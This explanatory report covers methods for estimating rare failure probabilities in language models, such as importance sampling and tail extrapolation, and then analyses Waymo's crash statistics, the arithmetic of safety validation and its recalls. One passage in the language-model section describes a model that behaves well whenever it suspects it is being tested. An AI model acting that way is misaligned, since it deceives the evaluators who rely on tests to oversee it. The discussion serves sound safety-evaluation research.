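The Center also gives an example of how structure inside a network could reveal a tiny probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if they all tend to respond to the same inputs, it could be as high as one in 100. A method that assumes independence can therefore be wrong by 38 powers of ten. The Center says its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, the weighting method also used for simulated crashes.

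*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two kinds of methods for estimating how often random inputs lead to a particular rare token in small language models that always choose the most probable next token. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. Both beat ordinary random sampling.

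One of the internal methods records the network's final internal values for many ordinary inputs and rescales them to remove correlations. It then splits each set of values into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and recombines the parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations to search for the rare token. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, unless the values follow a bell curve. The method may therefore include combinations that no real input could produce, which biases the estimate.

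### Training a copy of the model to fail

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues at Columbia Business School, 2026) estimates how often a model's random choice of words leads to a rare event for a fixed query. It uses importance sampling, drawing samples from an altered copy of the model.

1. Draw a batch of answers from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
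2. Adjust the copy's parameters to increase a stand-in for the event, minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. Raise λ if the importance weights in the batch have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.
4. After training, draw fresh answers from the copy and use their importance weights to estimate how often the original model would produce the event.

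The stand-in is needed because early batches contain no examples of the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, the stand-in is the log probability that the copy gives that word, averaged over positions. The penalty compares the copy's and the original's probabilities for every possible next token. It makes the copy less likely to produce the event in only a few ways when the original could produce it in many.

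The team tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token. Others required several tokens, or an answer that a simple classifier scored as profane.

Checking an estimate of one in a billion to a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion answers with plain sampling. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues avoided this by adding up the probability that the original model gave to the token at each position until it appeared. Every ordinary answer contributes information this way, even if it doesn't contain the token. For the rarest single-token events, the resulting reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

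After training, the method needed 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 on average. For single-token events between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Yang and colleagues compare this with a method by Angell and colleagues that shifts a model's internal values. That method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000, but it also requires examples of the harmful output.

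These results are more convincing than most in this area because the team knew the true probabilities, but the results cover only small models and answers of at most 50 tokens. Applying the method to an agent that might delete a database would require a good stand-in for that event. The team suggests using a step necessary for the deletion, such as issuing a delete command, and found in early experiments that errors grow as the stand-in becomes less specific.

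The stand-in can also miss an entire route to the event, as a traffic simulation can miss a kind of crash, and the estimate will then usually be too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in can miss a route even when the weights are roughly equal.

### Do unseen extremes continue the pattern?

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are useful only if queries beyond the test follow the same line as the ten worst queries in it. Extreme value theory predicts a regular pattern far enough out in the tail, but not how far out it begins. When Jones and colleagues plotted their results for whole answers, many, but not all, of the curves became roughly straight for large numbers of queries.

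Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, tested how much data such an extrapolation needs to estimate a probability to within 10% of its true value, 95% of the time. Even when the data exactly followed a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution, fitting that distribution took more samples than counting events for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. For a distribution that was only approximately generalised Pareto, more than a billion samples did not give an accurate estimate of a probability near one in a million at any threshold they tried.

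These tests were stricter than those of Jones and colleagues, who mostly aimed for the right power of ten. Using the line also means assuming ξ = 0 instead of estimating it. Ahn and colleagues found that extrapolation can need far fewer samples than counting when the type of distribution is known. But they also fitted two distributions to data with the same mean and variance, and the resulting tail probabilities differed by a factor of about 1,000. Assuming a type of distribution can therefore reduce the data needed, but it can also cause a very large error if the assumption is wrong.

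The pattern may not hold when the users change, even if the line fits the test data perfectly. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens otherwise. Queries from a small trial may not represent those sent after a public release, when new people use the model and find new tasks for it.

Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem, because an attacker doesn't choose queries at random. The simulated attackers in the study worked from fixed instructions and never learned from the model's answers. A real attacker can improve the queries that come closest to working, or repeat them. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, whereas the forecasts count each query once. The Alignment Research Center also notes that attackers may put more resources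 into the search than the developer did.

A failure with a separate cause may not appear in the test. In the invented example, suppose that one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that produces the behaviour 90% of the time. The 1,000 test queries have only a 2% chance of including the phrase, so the line would almost always look the same as before, and the forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 queries would still be 0.1. But those 100,000 queries have an 86% chance of including the phrase, which would raise the highest probability to 0.9.

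The separate cause could even be the test itself. The Alignment Research Center considers a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects that it is being tested. Elicitation probabilities measured in a test would then describe only how the model behaves in tests. The Center argues that such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, and so would cause harm far more often than a model that could do so only by accident. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to tell the two apart, but only if the estimator can detect these rare mistakes.

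Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the fitted line as queries come in. This would show when new users or new attacks have pushed the scores above the forecast, but it would not detect an odd phrase with a high score until somebody typed it.

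## What Waymo's driverless miles prove statistically

Developers of language models have to extrapolate from small tests, but a company with cars on the road can count its crashes. Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and publishes its crash record every few months. That record is now long enough to settle some questions about safety, but not how often its cars are involved in fatal crashes.

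### The record to June 2026

The September 2026 edition covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The previous edition covered 220.6 million miles through March. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

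| Kind of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injury crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injury crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injury crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

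The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals here treat crashes as independent events and the human figure as exact. Waymo's own intervals also allow for uncertainty in the human crash count, but this makes almost no difference because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The precision depends on the number of Waymo crashes, and three serious ones are enough to show a difference only because the expected number is much higher.

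### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of surface streets its cars use. It leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison.

Crash rates also vary within a county, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, the benchmark is 5 injury crashes per million miles.

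Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises its injury benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

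The rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that records only its own cars should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the crash rate would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police data don't include untouched vehicles either.

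Critics object that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, since it includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the related argument that such comparisons mainly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. The objection about old cars can be tested fairly well with insurance data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

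### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across several companies, 22% met that standard, and driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these.

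Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the 68% reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to include adds more uncertainty. But they would have had to miss two thirds of the reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to be as high as the human one.

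The 68% includes crashes that injured nobody, so it doesn't conflict with Waymo's 82%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, practically the same as Waymo's figure. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't come from a convenient choice of method, although both studies rely on crash reports and mileage that the company supplied.

Results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the difference must come from counting different crashes over different years. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Even if the true human rate were half that, Waymo's reduction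 would still be 80%.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the data they used. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes

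3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. The same calculation for outcomes that happen more often gives far smaller distances.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock noted that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, and at about 4 million miles a week it must have passed 275 million in July.

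However, the calculation requires a record without deaths, and news reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo car. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Both crashes are probably among the three in Waymo's most serious category, which doesn't separate deaths from injuries.

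With two deaths, the distance needed rises from 275 million to 578 million miles. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the human rate, but the 95% upper bound is 2.3, more than twice the human rate. To pass the test, the fleet would have to drive another 307 million miles without a third death, which would take about a year and a half at the current pace. Even if its true death rate were 80% below the human rate, the fleet would have only about an even chance of driving that far without another death.

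Deaths that other drivers caused belong in the test because the human rate includes them too, and removing them from only one side would bias the comparison. However, the national rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road, while this test counts the whole death against Waymo even when several vehicles were involved. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads. For both reasons, a fair local benchmark could differ considerably from 1.09.

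Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to compare deaths alone, and cites indirect evidence instead. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is encouraging, but human drivers had caused these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

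Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than a one-sided test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing about 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at Waymo's present pace.

### The same limit in 1993

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing a single copy for that long would take about 114,000 years. Running many copies in parallel helps, but not enough. They also did not accept the usual workaround, which was to have separate teams write several versions of the software and multiply the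 versions' failure probabilities together. That calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing this at such low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a failure-free test should lead people to believe. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

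t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will last another 1,000 hours, the assessor needs 99,000 hours of failure-free testing. Anyone who claims much more reliability than the test supports must have believed most of the claim before testing, based on evidence such as the design or the record of similar systems.

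### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have evidence besides road miles, because they review the design and test the system in simulation and on closed tracks before a car drives on public roads. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road miles, but it normally requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Nobody holds beliefs that detailed, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

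Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. Reliability researchers including Littlewood and Strigini developed the method, which has three steps.

1. **State partial confidence.** The assessors say only that, with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε.
2. **Take the least favourable prior that fits.** To show that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. No other prior consistent with step 1 gives a lower final confidence after a clean record.
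3. **Update on the miles.** After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's problem in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*. Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and let the goal ε be a hundredth of it. If the assessors start out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is

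n = ln[(0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90)] / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million.

Prior evidence has cut the distance to a quarter of RAND's figure. The saving depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is a hundredth of the human one or less | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Assessors with little prior confidence need more miles than RAND calculated because, under the least favourable prior, a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than a human driver, which makes it hard to detect. In the last row, the road test adds nothing because the assessors already believed what they set out to show. Under this method, much of the argument therefore depends on θ rather than on the miles. A safety case can support a high θ, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify 90% rather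 than 70% for a claim this ambitious.

Deaths drastically reduce the confidence. A rate of zero also satisfies "a hundredth or less", so the least favourable prior can now put its 90% at zero, which a single death rules out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also stating a lowest possible rate. But even if the whole 90% is at exactly a hundredth of the human rate, two deaths in 271.3 million miles reduce the confidence to under 2%. At that rate, the fleet would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more deaths. Assessors could start from a less ambitious goal, but they would count the same evidence twice unless they chose that goal without looking at the record.

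### Rare conditions inside the average

An average over the fleet includes rare conditions in proportion to how often the cars met them, so it is a fair measure of total harm in the same cities under the same conditions. Waymo also argues that its cars' crash rate would not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people face. That is convincing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, which the fleet must meet often, but not for situations it seldom meets.

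A condition that makes up 0.1% of the miles would account for about 220,000 of the 220.6 million miles driven through March 2026. If the cars had no failures in those 220,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that condition is about 14 per million miles. With the miles through June included and still no failures, the bound falls to 11 per million.

Human drivers in these cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A perfect record in this condition would therefore still be compatible with about three times the ordinary human rate of injury crashes, about 50 times the rate of serious crashes and about 1,000 times the death rate. Passing RAND's test within this condition alone would take 275 million miles in it, or 275 billion miles in all, which is about 1,300 years of driving at the present pace.

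A serious weakness of this kind would barely change the average. If Waymo's cars had ten times the ordinary human injury rate in that 0.1% of miles, those miles would account for about 10 of the 183 injury crashes. Without those ten crashes, the overall reduction would be 83% instead of 82%. Waymo's recalls concern rare situations, such as flooded roads, that would not have shown up in these totals.

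Even these bounds are optimistic, because they treat the miles as independent. Miles in floodwater come from a few storms, when many cars with the same software meet the same water on the same streets. A thousand of these miles can therefore provide much less information than a thousand miles driven on different days.

There is usually no human benchmark for such a condition either. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages. Jacobs reports that in the IIHS study, a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark. The cars may have more trouble at night, or robotaxis may just do more of their driving then. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, so it requires no mileage data, but it cannot show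 how crash rates differ.

Waymo breaks down its results by type of crash, and the improvement is uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the expected number (15 instead of 404). Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below (88 instead of 169), and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Even a single type of crash is still a very broad category. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down rare real-world situations. This is a fair criticism of how people use the totals, but the reduction in injuries is still real.

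### New software and new cities

RAND's calculation treats the fleet as one system with a constant failure rate. But Waymo changes its software and hardware, and its published totals combine all versions. Waymo defends this by noting that research on automatic braking also combines different manufacturers' systems, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each. It approves each new version through a separate safety process, so the crash record serves as a check afterwards.

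That check would take longer for rarer kinds of crashes. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes across the fleet, Waymo would need about 15 million miles, or roughly four weeks, for a good chance of distinguishing the increase from bad luck. For a doubling of serious crashes, which happen about once in 90 million miles, it would need about 900 million miles, or more than four years, and would have replaced the software many times by then.

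Miles driven before an update can still count if there is good reason to think that the update made nothing worse. If the old record gives 95% confidence in a safety claim, and engineers are 95% confident that the new version is at least as safe, then confidence that the claim holds for the new version is at least 90%. Each further update can lower that minimum a little more unless new miles make up for the loss.

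Waymo replies that its results have stayed stable as its operations widened. In a June 2026 post, it pointed to a larger Bay Area service, new airport trips and its first significant results from Atlanta, and wrote that "the safety performance remained robust" (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles.

Some of this stability is automatic, though, because the totals are cumulative and about 81% of the miles in the June total were already in the March one. Subtracting the March figures from the June figures isolates the newest quarter, provided that Waymo did not revise the older counts. In those 50.7 million miles, its cars had 27 injury crashes, compared with about 161 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 83% (interval 76% to 89%). They had no new serious crashes, compared with about eight expected. These quarterly results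 support Waymo's reply better than the cumulative percentages do.

Waymo's record in Atlanta is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that they have fewer serious ones. By June the cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have 56. They had no serious crashes, which Waymo's table shows as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

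The five cities also have a good deal in common, and Waymo notes that none of its data include appreciable snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver, where snow is common. It has also begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The success in Atlanta gives some reason to expect that ordinary street driving will carry over to another American city, but the 271 million miles provide no evidence of how the cars brake on ice.

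## Waymo's repeated failures in rare road situations

Waymo's recall filings describe in detail several situations that its cars encounter too rarely to affect the company's crash totals much. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and its maker will correct it. For a driverless car, the correction is usually new software or a limit on where the car may drive, so the fleet can stay on the road. Waymo issued five recalls of this kind in twelve months.

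| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Incidents Waymo reported | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | None |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Empty car swept away |
| June 2026 | Freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 | None reported |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | None |
| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 | Collision |

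Waymo writes the filings it sends to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, so the causes given in them are Waymo's own account.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and as a result it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the way.

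Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated the whole fleet's software to prioritize staying stopped. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that its cars now performed "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

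The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, and any that happened before the summer holidays must have had another cause.

Violations continued after the update. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, complained of five violations since Waymo reported the fix on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not get the new software until 17 November, but later cases are stronger. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December. The district's count reached 24 by mid-January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another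 event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding.

### What Austin's help achieved

In early December 2025 the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. The district's transport director said "another two or three violations" followed.

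In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites the Austin episode to support his warning that training on a known failure might not fix it. The episode is weak evidence because the account in School Transportation News describes a test and does not mention retraining on the recordings. The session was also too small to show whether the cars were safe around buses. Four hours might allow 100 encounters, and if the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no violations. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the rate was below one in 1,000. A parking lot may also lack the surrounding traffic that led the software to classify a car as being in the way.

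In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo completed the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. For example, if there had been 12 incidents in seven weeks before the fix and 13 in 30 weeks of term after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters.

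Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is better evidence in its favour. Austin recorded at least five violations between 1 December and 25 March, or about one every three weeks of term. At that rate, we would expect about seven more in the roughly 20 weeks of term since then, and the chance of none would be about one in 1,000. Unless Waymo's cars now meet far fewer school buses, their behaviour has probably improved. But the improvement came only months after the fix that was supposed to solve the problem.

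### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

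The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It called this an interim remedy and was still developing a permanent one when it filed the recall. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The earlier restriction didn't prevent this, possibly because it applied only to faster roads.

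### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached the signs and lights, and that police chased it.

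NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software is better at recognising work zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

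According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The later date may be when passengers could ride on freeways again.

The entries began again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two events, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymos entered a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker.

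On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. On 9 November three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recalls. Two days later the DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in its other cities and filed the closed-lanes recall on 19 November, with a permanent remedy still in development.

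### Why the June update was not enough

Waymo has attributed the closed-lane entries to "unusual circumstances", as The Straits Times paraphrases it in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That doesn't explain why the update failed, but the record suggests several possible reasons.

Closures vary widely, so better recognition of one kind may not carry over to another. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on ramps, in May they drove between cones, and the autumn closures involved cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles. Advance information about planned closures also cannot help when police start an unplanned traffic break.

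Changing how the software prioritizes hazards is difficult too. Even if work zones get more weight, some combinations of hazards will still lead to the wrong decision. Too much weight may make cars brake or swerve for work zones that aren't there, which is dangerous at freeway speed. The school-bus failure came from a similar conflict between two reasonable rules.

Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is part of the problem, because it can be hard to tell which training data will correct an unwanted behavior in such a system. The filings don't describe Waymo's software in enough detail to test this.

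The update may also have helped somewhat. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The filing does not include freeway mileage, but Waymo had added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September. The rate per mile hardly changed if its cars drove equally far on freeways in both periods, and it fell by 60% if they drove twice as far in the autumn.

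The entries also came in clusters, which makes a fix hard to judge. All 13 in the spring happened on three days, or about one bad day in 13. If bad days come at random, a fix that did nothing would still be followed by a quiet fortnight about a third of the time. It would take 38 quiet days to rule out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence. If there were no entries between late June and the end of September, the update passed this test, and the entries came back anyway. (The reported count starts on 1 October, which may only be where Waymo's review began.)

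### Recognising a hazard and still getting it wrong

The last of the five recalls concerns a crash in May 2026. A Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had not retained the order to stop while the officer was out of sight. This is probably the Austin crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), in which the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph and nobody was reported injured. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, so the absence of further crashes is still weak evidence that the update works.

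In this case, as with the flood and the buses, the car detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing. This limits the benefit of software that detects unfamiliar input, which is often the first safeguard developers propose for rare situations. Such software compares sensor input with the training data, so it might flag a flooded road if the training data contained no floods. Koopman points out that a rare situation can also be a new combination of ordinary things. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, but a person holding a loose pole with the same sign may be a construction worker controlling traffic. Each object is familiar, so a detector that checks them one at a time would not flag the scene.

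### Restricting operation and stopping safely

Developers can instead restrict the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate, to exclude situations it handles badly. A restriction works even if the model would never recognise the danger, but somebody has to know in advance where the danger is. A complete freeway ban rules out every freeway work zone, whereas Waymo's narrower limit of 6 November failed within three days.

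Broad restrictions, however, greatly reduce service. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days, and Waymo refused. The restriction would have prevented most encounters with school buses, but it would also have removed about eight hours of service a day.

Another safeguard is to stop when the software cannot find a safe way forward. The car in San Antonio would probably have survived if it had stopped before the water. But the car needs a safe place to stop, which a freeway may not offer, and stopping can create a new problem. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo that pulled over inside a coned-off area by a San Francisco freeway ramp in April 2024. Human drivers and other Waymos followed it in, and six Waymos got stuck.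 The first car's only other route was the freeway, which Waymo, as another safeguard, did not then allow its driverless cars to use in the Bay Area. Cars can also all stop at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco.

### Asking a remote assistant

A Waymo's software can send a question to a person in a remote centre when its confidence is low. Koopman considers this remote help essential for robotaxis outside tightly limited conditions, and gives four requirements for it to work.

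1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may include events from before the request, such as a "road closed" sign the car has already passed.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car often has no way to catch them.

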